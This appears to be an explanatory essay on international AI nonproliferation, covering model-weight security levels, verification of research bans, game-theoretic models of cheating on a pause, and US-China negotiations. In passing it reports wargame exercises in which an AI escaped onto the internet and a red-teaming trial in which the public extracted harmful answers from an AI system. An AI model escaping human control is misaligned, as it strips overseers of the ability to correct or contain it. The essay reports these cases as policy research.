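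The calculation assumes that China would have made no progress of its own. If Chinese researchers would have found half of each year's improvement themselves, measured in orders of magnitude, two years of theft would yield a 3.2-fold gain instead of a tenfold one. DeepSeek's models suggest that China's own progress matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computation, partly because of better algorithms. A thief also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method.

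The 24 months in which Aschenbrenner predicted leaks to China ended in June 2026. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A gap that small could come from espionage, published research or China's own discoveries, so it does not show whether Aschenbrenner was right about the leaks.

He thinks companies could fix the worst problems by copying secretive trading firms, whose employees could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation but rarely do. To resist a determined Chinese effort, they would need to go much further:

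- Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including those that only run finished models.
- Researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified material, after intensive vetting, and would accept monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.
- Running any code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would regularly try to break in.

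Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow research. A company that lost 10% of its speed might fall behind its American competitors, so few companies would volunteer to slow down. But if every American company accepted the same delay, the United States would keep most of its lead over China. The 10% figure is only his illustration, and his argument is weaker if the real slowdown is much larger.

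Aschenbrenner also cites a case from the Second World War. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and his colleagues turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their project. The secrecy helped because Fermi's paper would have corrected Bothe's mistake. A rival who measured graphite correctly would have lost only a little time.

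### A government project followed by a deal

Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can protect superintelligence. He cites a security expert who estimated that even after a company's crash effort on security, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines companies working with the state much as defence contractors do, and the core researchers moving to a secure site.

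He also proposes that close allies share in the project, as Britain did in the wartime atomic programme under the Quebec Agreement. A wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits, on the model of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted nonproliferation and safety rules.

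Hendrycks and colleagues would expect this plan to fail before the United States made its offer. Aschenbrenner wants to negotiate once China knows it cannot win, but under MAIM that is when China has most reason to attack. He recognises the danger and hopes the offer itself would discourage a last-minute strike. But China would then have to trust a promise it could no longer enforce. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant, though he suggests training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

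### RAND's security levels

A 2024 RAND study provides a way to test the claims about security. Based on interviews with 32 experts, it defines five levels of protection for model weights, according to which attackers each level should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same categories of attackers in their 2026 study of algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People | Time | Budget per operation |
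|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

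The staffing and budgets describe outside attackers. An employee needs far less money because he or she already has access.

Hendrycks and colleagues call for level 3 or 4, and Aschenbrenner for level 5. Level 5 is meant to stop attackers with 100 times the budget of those considered at level 4 and 1,000 times the budget of those at level 3. At level 3, a company keeps its weights in a few central places, lets employees use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and maintains two independent layers of defence. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Limiting the transfer speed helps protect weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days.

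Limits on data transfer speed cannot protect algorithmic secrets that are short enough to pass on in conversation. For these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the information so that few people know all of it. They think AI companies can probably begin work on level 3 now, while levels 4 and 5 might need government help and would change how researchers work, travel and talk to one another. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies cannot do it alone, but it also makes his 10% slowdown look optimistic. The target that Hendrycks and colleagues chose is more achievable.

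In 2024, AI companies were far from secure enough to keep their models from terrorists or rival states. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated its own security at 0 on a scale where a company would need about 1.5 to stop well-funded terrorists and 4 to have some chance of stopping the most capable states.

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already be taking the measures for the lower levels, which are close to ordinary industry practice. Levels 1 and 2 are not designed to stop a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee.

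## Whether the controls would hold and governments would accept them

### Open-weight models and small experiments

Better security at American AI companies does not limit access to the models that Chinese companies give away. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms, from startups to large companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

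The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. This might make American firms less dependent on China, but a terrorist group could download an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. To keep a capability from terrorists, governments would have to act before anyone published the weights, and for Chinese models they would need China's help. A ban on superintelligence can allow the models already in circulation, as MIRI's draft agreement does, but only while those models are too weak to cause great harm or do AI research on their own, a condition that becomes harder to meet with each stronger release.

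Knowledge of how to build better models may be harder still to contain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of those methods using less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing power. That is half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone own without declaring it, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

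But many ideas that work in experiments on a few chips fail in large training runs, and some of the most important ones show their full benefit only at scale. So a secret group would eventually want a big cluster, where inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the right skills, and most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

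Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. For hidden projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher favours software that screens code and calls in a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.

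The hardest case for verification is a secret data centre where AI systems do the research. Today, an illegal project needs scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do their work, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if governments signed it before AI research became fully automated. Scher remains uncertain how well verification would work.

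### How growing computing power shortens a pause

Even if no new methods leaked, companies would keep installing chips during a pause unless the agreement stopped them. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models an agreement between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and would have less and less to copy.

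If both countries pause AI development, the gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then calculates how likely discovery must be to deter countries from cheating on the agreement. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating undetected. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, the cheating country ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being better than restraint once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

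In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 from restraint and will pay up to that much for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this buys enough monitoring to discover a cheat after 18 months on average, with a 32% chance of discovery within the first 6.9 months. After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

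Gan chose these numbers for illustration. For the payoffs, Gan assumes that strategic control is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains by surviving, and that the two countries would share control equally after a race. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race. Gan also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, an instant restart when cheating is discovered, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats.

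Being overtaken during the pause counts as defeat, even though in the same model the leader could restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The next table shows how the 18.9-month figure depends on some of the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
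| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth it |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In Gan's underlying simulation, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart after catching a cheater, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. Governments that shared MIRI's view of the danger would face the same problem. MIRI's draft avoids it with a threat to destroy an illegal project, which does not require anyone to resume the race.

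MIRI's draft would also give governments more time than Gan's example does, because a cheater would have only the chips it had managed to hide. In Gan's example, the follower cheats with its country's whole research programme. The draft's governing council could also cap chip production. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking as the pause went on.

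The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published its own plan for a US–China agreement in July 2026, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide and otherwise through sales records (Scott Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is far longer than in Gan's example, largely because the secret project would have much less computing power. Better algorithms would shorten the time in both cases.

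### Containment or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should put resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with harm when it occurs, ahead of nonproliferation. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of training one is small for a state. They also argue that governments would have to watch more and more computers as costs fall, and that criminals would ignore licensing rules. MIRI's team accepts this point for home computers.

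Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation concentrates risk. If regulators allow only a few companies to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will expose every product built on it. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on containment would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them.

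Advocates of nonproliferation reply that some attacks outpace any defence. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that society can mostly manage misuse by terrorists and criminals, except for biological weapons, where the attacker may have the advantage. Vaccines can come too late even when they are developed extraordinarily fast. In the covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but more than a million people had already died.

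The case for resilience is stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered diseases, because defenders against cyberattacks can use the same tools as attackers and send out a fix within days. Narayanan and Kapoor show that leaky controls weaken with time, but such controls could still be useful if they delayed attackers by a few years while governments stockpiled protective equipment or developers repaired software.

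Resilience is little help if MIRI is right about superintelligence, because nobody would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation would look appealing, perhaps even necessary, to someone who expected that kind of superintelligence, but they don't expect it. Better evidence about enforcement would not settle this disagreement. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, calls it an "epistemic chasm" in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

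### Whether governments would agree and comply

The idea of a ban reached several legislatures in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes two bills that would prohibit superintelligence, one from Senator Bernie Sanders in the United States and one from the Labour MP Alex Sobel in Britain. More than 70 parliamentarians signed a letter pressing the British government to act, but the government refused. Canadian lawmakers have also begun a campaign.

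These efforts show that a ban has political support, but Britain and Canada have few of the world's AI chips. An agreement depends mainly on the United States and China. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign that they would agree on AI arms control.

Since then the two governments have at least discussed the subject. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

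The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these reported commitments would limit training or allow inspections of data centres.

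The United States has more to lose from a halt because it is ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. Alexander argues that China should welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race, though that reasoning would no longer apply if China caught up.

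Kokotajlo replies to sceptics that governments can change their minds quickly. His group has run about 100 exercises in which people play presidents, AI companies and AIs. In about four of them, an AI escaped onto the internet and the players then agreed to shut most data centres down. In some of those, the United States or China kept a small secret project going with smuggled chips. The exercises show how a crisis could lead to an agreement, but players in exercises designed by people who fear such a crisis may not behave as real presidents would.

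Signing an agreement would not guarantee compliance. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough of politics to halt training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Critics object that such regulators don't fit China's political system. Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, which may want a leading AI company to succeed. Local officials, who gain from growth and investment, also do much of the enforcement. During a national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

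The proposed remedy is to ask for competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, rather than independent ones. China's civil nuclear industry offers a model, because its regulators operate inside Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors. For AI, central inspection teams could watch local governments, and international inspectors could watch the central government.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA inspects only civilian sites that China has offered. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would also have to look for secret projects in places that China and the United States did not want them to see. China has reason to comply with a ban while it needs foreign chips, but it would lose less by cheating once it could make enough of its own.

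### How a halt would end

Most supporters of a halt expect AI development to resume one day, but earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to decide when. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly deal with what happens when a country wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

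Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

Under Finke's proposal, a country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice.

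An end date on the halt makes it easier for governments to sign, because they are not giving up advanced AI forever. It also favours any government that wants the halt to end, because the halt expires unless members agree to extend it. Finke acknowledges that companies confident of the end date would spend the halt preparing to speed up.

The conditions for ending the halt that are easiest to check are also the least informative about the danger. Governments could count AI accidents, but a low count would not show that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause accidents deliberately. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict.

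Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

The AI Futures Project would slow development instead of stopping it at once. In the scenario it recommends, *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China agree to let AI improve gradually until the mid-2030s. They then pause development when AI roughly matches the best human experts, and have huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

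Alexander argues for making progress during the agreement because the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to collapse, as nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia eventually did. Hidden projects would also have more time to succeed, and cheaper hardware would make them harder to find. If a halt collapsed after three years, researchers would have learned little from stronger models, whereas under the plan for slower progress they would already have had help from more capable AIs.

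Aschenbrenner would keep algorithmic advances secret and MIRI would prohibit some research, but the AI Futures Project's plan would make companies publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". He argues that openness would help outsiders spot dangerous practices and would stop one company or country from gaining a huge lead. But publication would also give those methods to secret projects, and governments could not take them back if the agreement failed.

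Computing power would keep growing under the plan, which creates the problem Gan describes. A five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The AI Futures Project proposes making new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. If the agreement failed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it, but only if they actually destroyed the data centres, and each would have a strong reason to keep its own.

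MIRI's Nate Soares prefers a shutdown. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He thinks the attempt might still produce warnings that persuade governments to stop. Kokotajlo thinks a shutdown would be less stable, but says he might support one if it proved more politically feasible.

Under either approach, somebody would eventually have to decide that superintelligence was safe to build. Kokotajlo admits that his plan depends on how well regulators judge the risk, and he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it. He and his coauthors put the chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it at 5–20%.
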